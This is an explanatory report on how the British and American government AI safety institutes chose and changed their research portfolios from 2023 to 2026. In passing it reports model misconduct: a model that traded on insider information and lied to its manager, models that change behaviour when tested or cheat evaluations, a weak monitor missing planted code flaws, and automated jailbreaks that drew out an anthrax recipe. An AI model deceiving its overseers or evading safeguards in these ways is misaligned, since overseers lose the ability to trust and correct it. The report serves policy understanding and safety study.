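# How the British and American government AI safety institutes set and revised their research portfolios, 2023–2026

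## What are the two institutes, and what research can they choose among?

The AI Security Institute, in Britain, and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, in the United States, are non-regulatory government bodies that study the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The two governments announced them in November 2023 under other names. Staff at both bodies test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, often before the developers release them.

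Neither institute has the staff or money to study everything that might go wrong with AI, so each has to choose. An institute's portfolio is the set of research lines it runs or funds, and the share of money, staff and attention each gets. Its remit is what its government has told it to work on or leave alone, which may not match its portfolio.

### The two bodies and their legal standing

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the British body as the AI Safety Institute at a summit of world leaders at Bletchley Park, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). In February 2025 the government changed "Safety" to "Security"; UK AISI abbreviates both names. The institute started inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up in July 2026. Under the plan in the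 Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), DSIT's functions go to several departments, and the institute goes to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government, although Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS* (2026) presented the change as a merger with the business department. The institute's website still named DSIT as the parent department when the two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, posted their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) on 30 November.

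The American body started under President Joe Biden as the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI). It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency for measurement and technical standards. In June 2025 the Trump administration turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and NIST (2025) announced that it would stay within the agency. The present name, CAISSI for short, came into use after 29 September 2026, when President Donald Trump signed an order replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The new term is now preferred in official federal documents, according to *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026). In federal usage "SI" therefore means the same as "AI" does elsewhere, so the centre's work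 is not limited to machines more intelligent than people.

Neither institute can order a company to hand over a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that UK AISI has no legal power to compel access and relies on developers' goodwill. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee list the lack of statutory powers for model access as one of ten gaps. The government may be moving towards such powers. In October 2026 it proposed a clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, the clause would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.

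The American centre also works through voluntary agreements with developers. In May 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said of AI models that "we're not going to regulate it" (quoted in ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). A year later, Trump signed an order that encourages, but does not require, developers to give the government access to advanced models 30 days before release. Earlier drafts set the period at 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

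Voluntary cooperation has still produced a good deal of testing. UK AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to get access to Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing in April 2026, The New York Times reported. Companies also benefit, because the institute's staff tell them about weaknesses, which the companies then try to fix. But a company could stop taking part if it no longer found this useful.

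### Four kinds of work

The research open to the institutes falls roughly into evaluations, alignment research, societal-impact research and security work.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. One UK AISI evaluation is a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would usually take a skilled human hacker 20 hours. In spring 2026 the institute found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete it much faster, according to The New York Times. Evaluators can also give many models comparable tests and track the differences over time. When UK AISI did this for hacking skills, it found that two recent open-weight models (whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

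Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. UK AISI's researchers study, for example, whether models recognise when they are being tested and change their behaviour. A model that behaved well only when it detected a test would pass its evaluations but could still do harm afterwards. The institute also researches control, which is how people can oversee a system even if it is somewhat misaligned. Both kinds of research respond to concern about loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system.

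Societal-impact research examines how AI affects people and institutions. UK AISI found in large-scale persuasion experiments that chatbots can shift people's political opinions.

Security work covers how AI can be used for cyberattacks, chemical or biological weapons and crime, and how to protect AI systems from attack. The New York Times watched four of the British institute's experts try to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. The chatbot refused when they asked in various ways, but after they ran an algorithm that sent it thousands of automated prompts, it produced a recipe with a list of materials and equipment.

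These kinds overlap because "evaluation" names a method and the other three name subjects. The network-attack test and the anthrax exercise are both evaluations by method and security work by subject. An experiment on whether a model can detect that it is being tested is both an evaluation and alignment research. Persuasion is harder to place because it belongs to societal impact when the concern is voters' independence of mind, and to security when the concern is a hostile state that wants to sway them.

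The categories in the institutes' own lists also overlap. The AI Security Institute gives seven examples of its research areas: cyber misuse, safeguards, alignment, control, autonomy, human influence and societal resilience. None is called "evaluations", because most of them involve testing. Manipulation of people appears under both autonomy and human influence. Autonomy also covers AI systems that copy themselves or conduct their own AI research.

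NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's official page, lists six duties, which mainly concern evaluations and security. The centre is to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as those in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It is also to compare American systems with those of adversaries, and to look for backdoors (hidden ways into a system) and other covert behaviour in foreign systems. Some duties are hardly research, such as guarding American technology against burdensome foreign regulation. The duties do not name alignment or societal impact, but the centre's research blog has a post on models that cheat in evaluations, a problem alignment researchers also study.

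Labels are therefore weak evidence about a portfolio. An institute can meet part of a minister's request for more security work by relabelling work already under way, and researchers can continue a line of research that has gone out of favour if they find a security reason for it.

### Why a government body chooses differently

Ministers and presidents decide what the two institutes study, whereas managers decide for a company's safety researchers, and trustees and donors for a charity's. An election or a change of prime minister can therefore alter the institutes' remit. Lutnick reshaped the American institute at Trump's direction. Burnham moved the British one within days of taking office, and SC Media UK's *How The UK’s Recent Cabinet Changes Could Impact Cybersecurity* reported that he also appointed a new AI minister. Neither change needed a legislative vote. Congress may make the American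 institute harder to reshape. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill that would put it into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

Both institutes are also publicly funded, UK AISI with £66 million a year and the American centre with about $10 million. Legislators can therefore ask what they are getting for the money, and a private company could ignore such questions more easily. In August 2026 members of Congress began asking why the American centre had stopped publishing its reports on particular AI systems, according to the Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026).

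The institutes also depend on companies for access. A developer's own researchers can examine how it built a model, but an outside body sees only what the developer agrees to show. It is not entirely clear how much UK AISI sees. The institute describes its access to companies' development approaches as privileged, but The New York Times reported that its researchers receive no information about how companies train their top models. Perhaps the institute learns about safety measures but little about training. Either way, the arrangement favours questions that outsiders can answer by prompting a finished model. It also makes open-weight models attractive to study, because anyone can download them without permission. CAISI has published evaluations of two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, though its duty to assess adversaries' systems would be enough to explain that choice.

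Sunak argued for accepting these constraints on the grounds that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework". Government bodies also have partners that a charity would struggle to get. UK AISI works with Britain's national security agencies, and it shares some findings only with certain government agencies and companies.

Other parts of government may also take over some of the work, so a subject missing from the American centre's portfolio may be handled by another agency. The centre leads unclassified evaluations. In an order of 2 June 2026, printed in the Federal Register (2026), Trump assigned the development of a classified benchmarking process to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. They must consult NIST, among others.

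### Three levels at which a portfolio can change

An institute's research portfolio can change in its stated remit, its allocation of money and staff, or its published output. A change in one of these often doesn't appear in the others, or appears much later.

The centre's renaming in autumn 2026 appears to have been mostly a change of vocabulary, whereas the 2025 renaming came with a new statement of purpose. In June 2025 NIST described CAISI as industry's main point of contact in government for testing and collaborative research on commercial AI systems. The centre's present remit opens with the same sentence, with "SI" in place of "AI". Its duties to work with the defence, energy and intelligence agencies and to resist foreign regulation are also worded almost identically.

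An institute's allocation of staff and money is the best guide to what it values, but also the hardest level to observe. Allocation changes slowly because managers have to recruit specialists and finish existing projects. Most of the public figures are totals. The AI Security Institute reports more than 100 technical staff and over £15 million in grant funding besides its annual budget, but these figures don't show how much goes to cyber misuse or human influence.

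UK AISI's persuasion study came out in 2025, after the institute had put "Security" in its name. The study alone doesn't show that societal-impact research continued after the change, because researchers may only have been finishing earlier work. A 2026 research list still includes human influence and societal resilience, which makes it more likely that the research continued, but the list doesn't show how large the effort is.

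A lack of publications is also hard to interpret. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that the American centre had stopped publishing its research. But a month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had described it as part of the administration's framework for testing frontier systems before deployment, so its staff may well have kept testing models without publishing the results. Publication also did not stop completely, since NIST has released draft guidance under the CAISSI name on how to measure "uplift", the extra ability a person gains from using AI.

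Governments, names and remits changed as follows between 2023 and December 2026.

| Date | Government | Name of the body | Remit or change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2023 | UK: Sunak, Conservative | AI Safety Institute | Test advanced AI; study its risks |
| Nov 2023 | US: Biden, Democrat | US AI Safety Institute | Safety tests and guidelines |
| Jul 2024 | UK: Starmer, Labour | Unchanged | New government |
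| Jan 2025 | US: Trump, Republican | Unchanged | New administration |
| Feb 2025 | UK: Starmer | AI Security Institute | Emphasis on security |
| Jun 2025 | US: Trump | CAISI | Industry's contact point for testing |
| Jun 2026 | US: Trump | CAISI | Classified benchmarking to other agencies |
| Jul 2026 | UK: Burnham, Labour | AI Security Institute | Transfer to Cabinet Office |
| Sep–Oct 2026 | US: Trump | CAISSI | New name, much the same duties |
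| Oct 2026 | UK: Burnham | AI Security Institute | Inspection powers proposed for government |
| Nov 2026 | US: Trump | CAISSI | Reports of informal White House oversight |

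## What did the British institute work on first?

The British institute grew out of a unit that Rishi Sunak's government set up mainly to help the country build and use AI. In April 2023 Sunak and his technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. Foundation models are the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* set out plans for the Taskforce to spend the money on infrastructure for these models and on AI for public services, with the first pilots due within six months. Safety was part of the plan, largely as a way to encourage adoption. Donelan argued that safe and reliable systems would give businesses and the public the confidence to use AI.

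Within two months the emphasis had moved to safety. At a Downing Street meeting in May, Sunak asked the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic why they had signed a declaration that compared the risk from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Each agreed to let the government test models before release, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). In June the technology investor Ian Hogarth became chair of the Taskforce. A key focus would now be safety research in the run-up to an autumn summit, according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*.

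In September the unit took the name Frontier AI Taskforce. In its first progress report, it attributed the new name to the risks from frontier models, such as cyberattacks and biological threats (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). Three of the seven founding members of its advisory board came from national security, including the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Security officials therefore had a formal role in the programme well over a year before the institute put "Security" in its name.

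### The founding functions and priorities

Sunak launched the AI Safety Institute at Bletchley Park on 2 November 2023, and the Taskforce's researchers became its first staff. The work on adoption and national capability stayed in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) as ordinary policy. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (DSIT, 2023), the founding policy paper, gave the institute's mission as "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. Its three functions were to evaluate advanced systems, drive foundational safety research, and pass information between governments, companies, academics and the public. It would not declare any system safe or decide on releases.

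The department expected early evaluations to cover four subjects, including dual-use capabilities, which have both legitimate and harmful uses. More capable systems might help hostile users do damage, so testers would measure how much a model could assist with cybercrime, biology and chemistry, persuasion, disinformation and acquiring weapons.

The department listed societal impacts because the harms that AI already caused would probably grow as more people used it. This broad heading included psychological effects, privacy, bias, discrimination and trust in institutions. The department expected to do some of this work after a model's release, with usage data and incident reports.

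The need to test system safety and security was more immediate, because existing safeguards could not stop a determined person from misusing a model. Loss of control was the most speculative subject. The department feared that dangerous abilities might emerge unexpectedly as systems became more autonomous, so testers would look for models that could deceive their operators, copy themselves or adapt to attempts to intervene.

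The plans for foundational research were looser. Possible projects included tools to find bias in training data, ways to measure AI's diffuse effects on society, and safer methods of open-source release. The department wanted the institute to choose research that companies and universities were neglecting. It did not rank the subjects or give any of them a share of the budget, which left the institute's managers a lot of discretion.

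### Why evaluations came first

Ministers wanted evidence quickly. The Frontier AI Taskforce's second progress report, published in October 2023, expected a handful of companies to finish training much more capable models in the first half of 2024 (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). At Bletchley, the government set the institute a first milestone of having an evaluation process ready in time for this next generation of models, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). Foundational research could hardly have produced results by then.

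The companies had also offered access, but Sunak had announced it as "early or priority access" before anyone had settled the technical details. TIME reported that the government first asked for the models' weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, and that the companies refused to hand over their most valuable property. Officials dropped the request when they realised that they could do the testing they wanted through a chat interface. They agreed to work on the companies' computers, and in return the companies promised not to log the tests or make individual testers identify themselves.

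In the Bletchley agreement, ten governments, the European Union and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta recognised the importance of working together on testing models before and after release, but the text bound none of the companies. It also referred to governments' role in evaluating models developed within their own countries, and most of the companies were American.

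There was no agreed way to run such tests, and the department saw a gap for government to fill. Most evaluations of the leading models took place inside the companies that made them, there was no common standard of quality, and outsiders could not verify the results. The department also argued that only governments could run tests that required secret knowledge, such as details of weapons. This was a reason to favour national-security subjects over bias or privacy, which universities could study without such knowledge.

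Evaluations also suited an organisation with almost no staff. DSIT employed only one frontier AI researcher when Hogarth arrived in June 2023, so the Taskforce relied on partners that already had tests or relevant skills. ARC Evals, a non-profit later called METR, had tested whether OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems could replicate autonomously. Trail of Bits, a security company, supplied expertise in cyberattacks. Hogarth (2023) reported that the Taskforce had 11 partners by the time of the summit.

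### The approach of early 2024

By February 2024 the institute had 23 technical researchers and had started testing models before release, according to Hogarth (2024), in *AI Safety Institute*, the third progress report. A few days later the AI Safety Institute (2024) published its approach to evaluations, which combined four techniques:

- Automated assessments put large sets of questions to many models. They are broad but shallow, and they show where to look more closely.
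- In red-teaming, experts spend time with a model, probing what it can do and trying to break its safeguards.
- Human uplift studies compare people who have a model's help with people who have only existing tools, such as web search.
- Agent evaluations give a model tools and a task with several steps, and measure how much it can do by itself.

Uplift studies come closest to measuring how much a model adds to what a bad actor could do without it, which is what matters for misuse. A model may score highly on an automated test by reciting dangerous facts that anyone can find online, without adding much risk. But uplift studies are slow, and the institute planned them only for key domains.

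The founding priorities had narrowed in three months. Work on misuse now focused on chemistry, biology and cyberattacks, where the institute thought the harm could be largest. The societal-impact programme now covered how interacting with AI affects people and what tasks they use it for. The institute no longer mentioned privacy or trust in institutions by name, although it did present a study of bias in career advice. Rumman Chowdhury, whom the Taskforce had recruited in October for her expertise in social harms, left the core team, and Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, took over the societal-impact work.

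The institute said it chose subjects by two criteria. A risk had to be significant and plausible, and the institute or a partner had to have the skills to test for it. The second criterion meant that the portfolio depended partly on which tests and experts were already available. The institute had too few staff to test every model release, so it picked models by estimated risk, using rough indicators such as the computing power used to train them and how widely available they would be.

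The same paper described experiments that the government had shown to delegates at Bletchley. The institute's researchers had asked a series of language models 101 microbiology questions, and accuracy rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. Most of the evidence on loss of control came from partners. Apollo Research, a company that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, set up a model as a stock trader at a fictional firm, told it that insider trading was illegal, put it under pressure and gave it an inside tip. The model traded on the tip 70% of the time and often lied to its manager about it. Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had a weaker model check a stronger model's code for deliberately planted flaws, and the weaker model missed them about half the time.

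The institute acknowledged that these were demonstrations for policymakers and not robust research. Apollo's demonstration used a single artificial scenario, so it showed that a model could deceive its user but not how often one would do so in ordinary work.

In February the institute also announced foundational research, alongside its evaluations, on how models reach their outputs, how to change their behaviour and how to align them. It hired Geoffrey Irving, who had run a Google DeepMind team working on the alignment of very capable systems, to help lead its research. But Hogarth called evaluations the institute's first major project, and they made up most of the work it made public before the election.

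### The first published results

The institute published its first test results on 20 May 2024, just before the second AI summit, which was held in Seoul. *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* covered five language models already in public use. The institute identified the models by colour instead of by name, and it did not run every test on every model.

| Area | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 83 public hacking puzzles for high-school students | Best models solved more than half |
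| Cyber | 12 public puzzles for university students | Some success at reverse-engineering files, none elsewhere |
| Chemistry and biology | Over 600 private questions by experts | Most models level with human experts |
| Agents | Software tasks that take an expert under an hour | Two models completed 20–40%, a third under 10% |
| Agents | Tasks that take an expert more than four hours | None completed |
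| Safeguards | Harmful questions, asked plainly | Mostly low compliance; up to 28% for one model |
| Safeguards | Harmful questions with a simple attack, five attempts | All models complied at least once on almost every question |

The cyber puzzles required a model to find hidden text, for instance by breaking weak encryption. Each model had three attempts and needed to succeed only once. Because the public puzzles might have been in the models' training data, the institute wrote ten private ones, and the models did about equally well on those. This is reassuring, although ten is a small sample.

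The chemistry and biology scores are harder to interpret. The human experts were a demanding comparison because they had PhDs or relevant work experience, could search the web and had up to an hour for each question. But there were few of them: two for basic biology, three each for advanced chemistry and laboratory automation, and 11 who each answered some of the advanced biology questions. Another model graded the answers. It almost never passed an answer that a human grader had marked wrong, but it often disagreed with people about partial credit. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, its agreement with human graders was 0.52, compared with 0.8 between human graders. More importantly, the questions tested knowledge, so they could not show whether a novice with a chatbot would succeed in a laboratory. The institute said it was running randomised trials to find out.

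On short tasks, the agents failed because of small mistakes, such as syntax errors in their code. On long tasks, they planned well but did not test their solutions enough or correct early errors.

The safeguards finding was the strongest. It held for all four models the institute tested, and the attacks were basic and used only the companies' standard interfaces. The institute also checked whether an attack made a model less competent, since harmful instructions are less dangerous if they are wrong. It could not publish scores for harmful answers, so it asked the models harmless questions on similar subjects before and after the attack. Accuracy did not fall substantially, which suggests that the harmful answers were often correct.

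Models have since surpassed these scores. They completed just over 10% of apprentice-level cyber tasks in early 2024 and 50% by the time of the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. In 2025 the institute tested the first model that could complete expert-level tasks.

The results included scores for three of the institute's four founding priorities but none for societal impacts. On that priority, the institute said only that it was studying AI's direct effects on users. Such research needs human participants and ethical oversight, so the gap may reflect how long the work takes rather than a low priority. As a result of the gap, the institute's first public evidence was mainly about security and autonomy.

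### Inspect

The institute ran these tests on its own software, Inspect, which it released in May 2024 under an open-source licence that let anyone use it for free. *AI Safety Institute launches evaluations platform* described it as a library that testers can use to examine and score a model's knowledge, reasoning or autonomy. Inspect handles the parts that most tests have in common. It can send prompts to a model, hold a conversation over several turns, supply the tools that an agent needs, and have another model grade the answers.

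Building shared tools was a portfolio choice because the institute had only about 30 technical researchers, and writing software for others left them less time for their own tests. There was a good argument for doing so, since the institute could not evaluate every model, and results from different laboratories are hard to compare when each writes its own code. In the AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), Hogarth presented open-source software as a way to coordinate companies, universities and governments across borders. Because the field had no agreed method, a widely used tool could also make the institute's way of testing a common one, without the institute needing legal power to impose it.

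Other governments and some leading developers were already using Inspect by November 2024, according to *Our First Year*, a review by Ilott and Leung, the institute's director and chief technology officer. But sharing the software did not give outside researchers early access to models, and the institute kept its most sensitive questions and methods private so that developers could not train their models to pass the tests. Inspect made it easier to test models, but was much less useful for studying what happens when a hospital or a school uses one.

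### Criticism of model testing

Three days before the results came out, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies how data and AI affect society, argued in *Safety first?* (2024) that this whole approach was failing to provide assurance that AI was safe. The institute drew on conversations with dozens of people who work on evaluations and on safety in other industries.

Its most basic objection was that a model's safety depends partly on how the model is used. Regulators can judge a drug partly because they know roughly who will take it and for what. A general-purpose model may end up in thousands of products, and testing the model reveals little about how people will behave when they use those products. Small changes after a test can also alter a model's behaviour or override its safeguards, so the version the institute examines may differ from the one that reaches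 the public. And developers can game a test by training a model on its questions.

The Ada Lovelace Institute thought that voluntary access made these problems worse. Three of the four major developers had failed to give the safety institute the early access it had requested to their latest models. When the safety institute did get access, it could usually only send prompts and could not see the training data. The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted laws to compel access and to let the safety institute and other regulators block dangerous releases. It also wanted the safety institute to test products in particular settings, together with the regulators for those sectors.

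The complaint about access was fair in May 2024, but it soon became less so. By then the institute had tested at least one frontier model before release. TIME later reported that the institute had tested Google's Gemini Ultra early and found no significant new risks. By January 2025 the institute had tested at least three models before launch, including ones from OpenAI and Anthropic. It was still unclear whether the tests made those models safer, because the institute often did not disclose its results or how the companies had responded.

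The institute conceded most of the argument about the limits of testing. In its May results, it acknowledged that people might use models in ways its tests had not anticipated, and said that its work gave no assurance that a model was safe or unsafe. Hogarth wrote in the fourth progress report that many risks would come from how people deploy a model, and announced a programme to make society more resilient. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published that autumn, the institute accepted that the science was too young for certification. It maintained that independent tests were still worth doing because they let governments check companies' claims and helped developers fix weaknesses. It hoped eventually to retest models after major updates.

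The two sides were closer on the value of evaluations than the criticism suggests. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024), a longer study based on 16 expert interviews, ranked the possible uses of evaluations by how workable they were at the time. Exploring risks to inform policy came first, and mandatory testing before a product's release came last. Exploring risks is much the same as minimising surprise, the AI Safety Institute's founding mission. The low ranking of mandatory testing is also in tension with the demand for powers to block releases, since a regulator could not use such powers well without better tests than those available. The study's answer was that companies had little reason to support better tests until the law required them.

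The main disagreement was over who should study AI products in use. British policy left that to existing regulators, who were to regulate AI lightly at the point of use, as *From Turing to Tomorrow* describes, so the institute could reasonably concentrate on models. But the regulators lacked the institute's technical staff and access to developers, so this division of work risked leaving the study of deployed products to bodies less equipped for it. Giving the institute or the regulators new powers was up to ministers and Parliament, and Sunak's government had not done so when it lost the election in July 2024.

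## Why did Britain rename its institute, and what left its remit?

Labour won the July 2024 general election after promising "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", as Computer Weekly reported. Peter Kyle, who became technology secretary, had said that Labour would put the AI Safety Institute on a statutory footing and make frontier developers release their safety data, according to the newsletter Transformer. These steps would have made the institute less dependent on the goodwill of ministers and companies.

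The new government kept the aim in the King's Speech, its first list of planned laws, but gave no details, according to *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech* by the law firm Bird & Bird. In 2026, Ritchie's *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* still urged the government to keep the promise.

By January 2025 ministers were talking mainly about growth. Kyle had asked Matt Clifford, a technology investor, to write the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), which dealt mostly with data centres, skills and the use of AI in business and public services. Clifford also recommended that the government expand the institute's research on evaluations, foundational safety and societal resilience, meaning society's ability to cope as AI spreads. The government agreed the same day, so a month before the renaming it had publicly accepted that the institute should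 do more research on AI's effects on society. It also said it intended to make the institute a statutory body.

### Kyle's announcement and letter

Kyle announced the new name, the AI Security Institute, at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. On 24 February he explained the remit in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science and technology committee.

Kyle (2025) told Onwurah that the institute would "not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech". He wrote that his department was already dealing with those issues through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports projects to reduce bias and discrimination, and through its work on AI assurance, which aims to ensure that organisations adopt AI safely. He did not offer either programme extra money, staff or access to unreleased models.

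In *AI Security Institute* (2025), a written statement to Parliament on the same day, he said the new name better described priorities the team had "always focussed on". This was not quite right, because the original remit had included bias, although little of the institute's published work had ever dealt with it. In *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the 2023 launch announcement, the government had promised to explore all the risks, "from social harms like bias and misinformation" to loss of control.

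Kyle created one new team, on criminal misuse, to work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. One of its first subjects was AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Reports of such images online had quadrupled in a year, Kyle said in Munich, according to *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*. He also gave the example of fraudsters who had impersonated bank officials on a live video call and stolen $25 million. These are more ordinary crimes than the weapons and network attacks that had dominated the institute's early tests. The team took a while to build, and the institute was still recruiting for it in July, when it published *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?*

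Kyle also instructed the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, open or closed. He probably had Chinese models in mind, since he had mentioned the Chinese developer DeepSeek earlier in the Munich speech, and he praised American companies for taking security risks seriously. The government would share the results with allies but not with the public.

The institute was to assess dual-use science with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence, and to draw on the National Cyber Security Centre's expertise. Kyle said in the letter that this work would continue, so it changed mostly in emphasis.

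Finally, he kept risks from the models themselves in the remit. In Munich he said that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic". Some of the press missed this, probably because the government had left loss of control out of its press release. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, reported for Fortune that the institute no longer appeared to be focusing on AI running amok.

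In the same press release, the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Kyle promised that the institute's work "won't change", while his department announced that the institute would not focus on bias. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* set the two statements side by side. They seem to contradict each other, and are compatible only if the institute had already been doing very little on bias.

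### Explanations for the change

Kyle explained the change to Onwurah by saying that it brought the government "into line with public expectations of an organisation like the Institute". He cited no poll or consultation, so his assertion is the only evidence for this explanation.

There is more evidence that economic growth motivated the change. Kyle argued in Munich that businesses will only use AI if they can trust it, and the UK government wrote that the revitalised institute would boost public confidence and drive uptake. This motive fits the Action Plan and explains why a government that wanted rapid adoption kept funding an institute that looks for dangers. But it doesn't explain why the government removed bias from the institute's remit. A bank or hospital might well hesitate to buy a system that discriminates, and Clifford had asked the government to build public trust with particular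 attention to marginalised groups.

Kyle also cited the institute's own results, saying that models had reached PhD level on chemistry and biology questions for the first time in 2024 and that testers had got around the safeguards of every model they tried. These results are the best-documented reason for doing more security work. They would justify stopping other work only if the institute was short of staff or money, and Kyle did not argue that it was.

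Many observers thought the real reason for the renaming was to align with Washington. A few days before the Munich speech, Britain and the United States had both refused to sign a declaration on inclusive AI at a summit in Paris. The US vice-president, JD Vance, told that summit he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. Meyer saw the renaming as part of a British strategy of aligning with Trump. The British government gave other reasons for not signing, citing concerns about global governance and national security, and a lack of "practical clarity", according to Computing's *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’*.

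The evidence for the Washington explanation is circumstantial, consisting of the timing and the odd reference to freedom of speech. The institute's 2023 founding paper had not listed free speech as a subject, so there was nothing to remove. The reference makes more sense as reassurance to people who regard research on disinformation as a step towards censorship, a common view in Trump's party. On the other hand, Kyle kept loss of control, hardly a priority for Vance, in the remit, and the American institute still had "Safety" in its name until June. American politics may well have affected the timing and the wording, but neither government has published anything that shows it did.

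### Objections to the narrower remit

According to the British broadcaster LBC, Michael Birtwistle, associate director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, said he was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly cut bias from its AI institute's scope, and pointed to scandals over biased AI in countries including Australia and the Netherlands. He also told Meyer that it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for such harms. Kyle responded in his letter ten days later by naming two programmes, though arguably neither was a plan for frontier models.

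The AI Now Institute, an American research group, was more worried about the security work itself. Its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, took the defence partnership as a sign that the government was turning to the military use of frontier models. She argued that hackers can exploit weaknesses in such models and that adversaries can extract sensitive data from the training material. She welcomed the possibility that the British institute would investigate this, but feared it would examine the systems superficially and give them a "clean chit before they are ready". She wanted safety evaluations to be insulated from industry partnerships.

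Khlaaf's point about independence had some force. The same day it renamed the institute, the government announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using Claude models in public services. A separate unit handled the agreement, but the government was now pursuing a partnership with a company whose models its institute tested. That is a conflict of interest, though Khlaaf did not identify a test that it had distorted.

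Criticism also came from the opposite direction. Bhatti, writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argued that even the narrower institute paid too much attention to risk. Her article, *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions*, said the government should have created an "AI Solutions Institute" to spread good practice in using AI.

Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, defended the change by saying that its focus had been on security from the start. Kyle defended it in Munich by saying that the institute's staff are scientists, who do not decide what counts as bias because "they are not politicians – nor should they be". People disagree about what a fair outcome is, and an unelected technical body has no special authority to settle the matter, so Kyle's argument is a good reason for the institute not to issue verdicts on bias. But it is a weak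 reason not to study bias, since a scientist can measure whether a model gives different career advice to men and women without ruling on what is fair.

### The persuasion experiments

Meyer went further than Birtwistle and wrongly reported that the institute was "no longer keeping an eye on societal risks". Its later research still covered them, most clearly in the persuasion experiments.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, run between December 2024 and May 2025. Five of its ten authors worked at the institute, and *Science* published the study on 4 December 2025. The third experiment included a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o from 27 March 2025, so the team was still collecting data at least about six weeks after the renaming.

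Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed the issue by text with one of 19 models, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers had told the model to argue for a particular position on one of 707 issues. They measured persuasion as the difference in average final opinion between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 percentage points and GPT-4.5 by 10.5. In a follow-up to the first experiment, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained after a month.

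The researchers also compared possible sources of persuasive power. In the table below, post-training is the further training developers give a model after it has learned from a large body of text.

| Change | Extra effect on opinion (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 |
| OpenAI's newer post-training of GPT-4o | 3.5 |
| A second model picks the most persuasive reply (open-weight models) | 2.3 |
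| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Information about the participant | 0.4 |

The small effect of personal information is surprising, because much of the public worry had been about messages tailored to individuals. Making many factual claims worked better, but the claims became less accurate as the models became more persuasive. When the March version of GPT-4o was told to rely on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims do not seem to explain the persuasion, since telling a model to make things up did not make it more convincing.

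The most worrying result for a security institute may be that Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, moved opinion by about 9 points when a second model selected its replies. That is roughly as much as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A campaign or a hostile state could therefore get a persuasive system without going through a large company's safeguards. The study's main weakness is that it paid its participants, and Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledged that voters may not choose to sit through long, fact-heavy political conversations.

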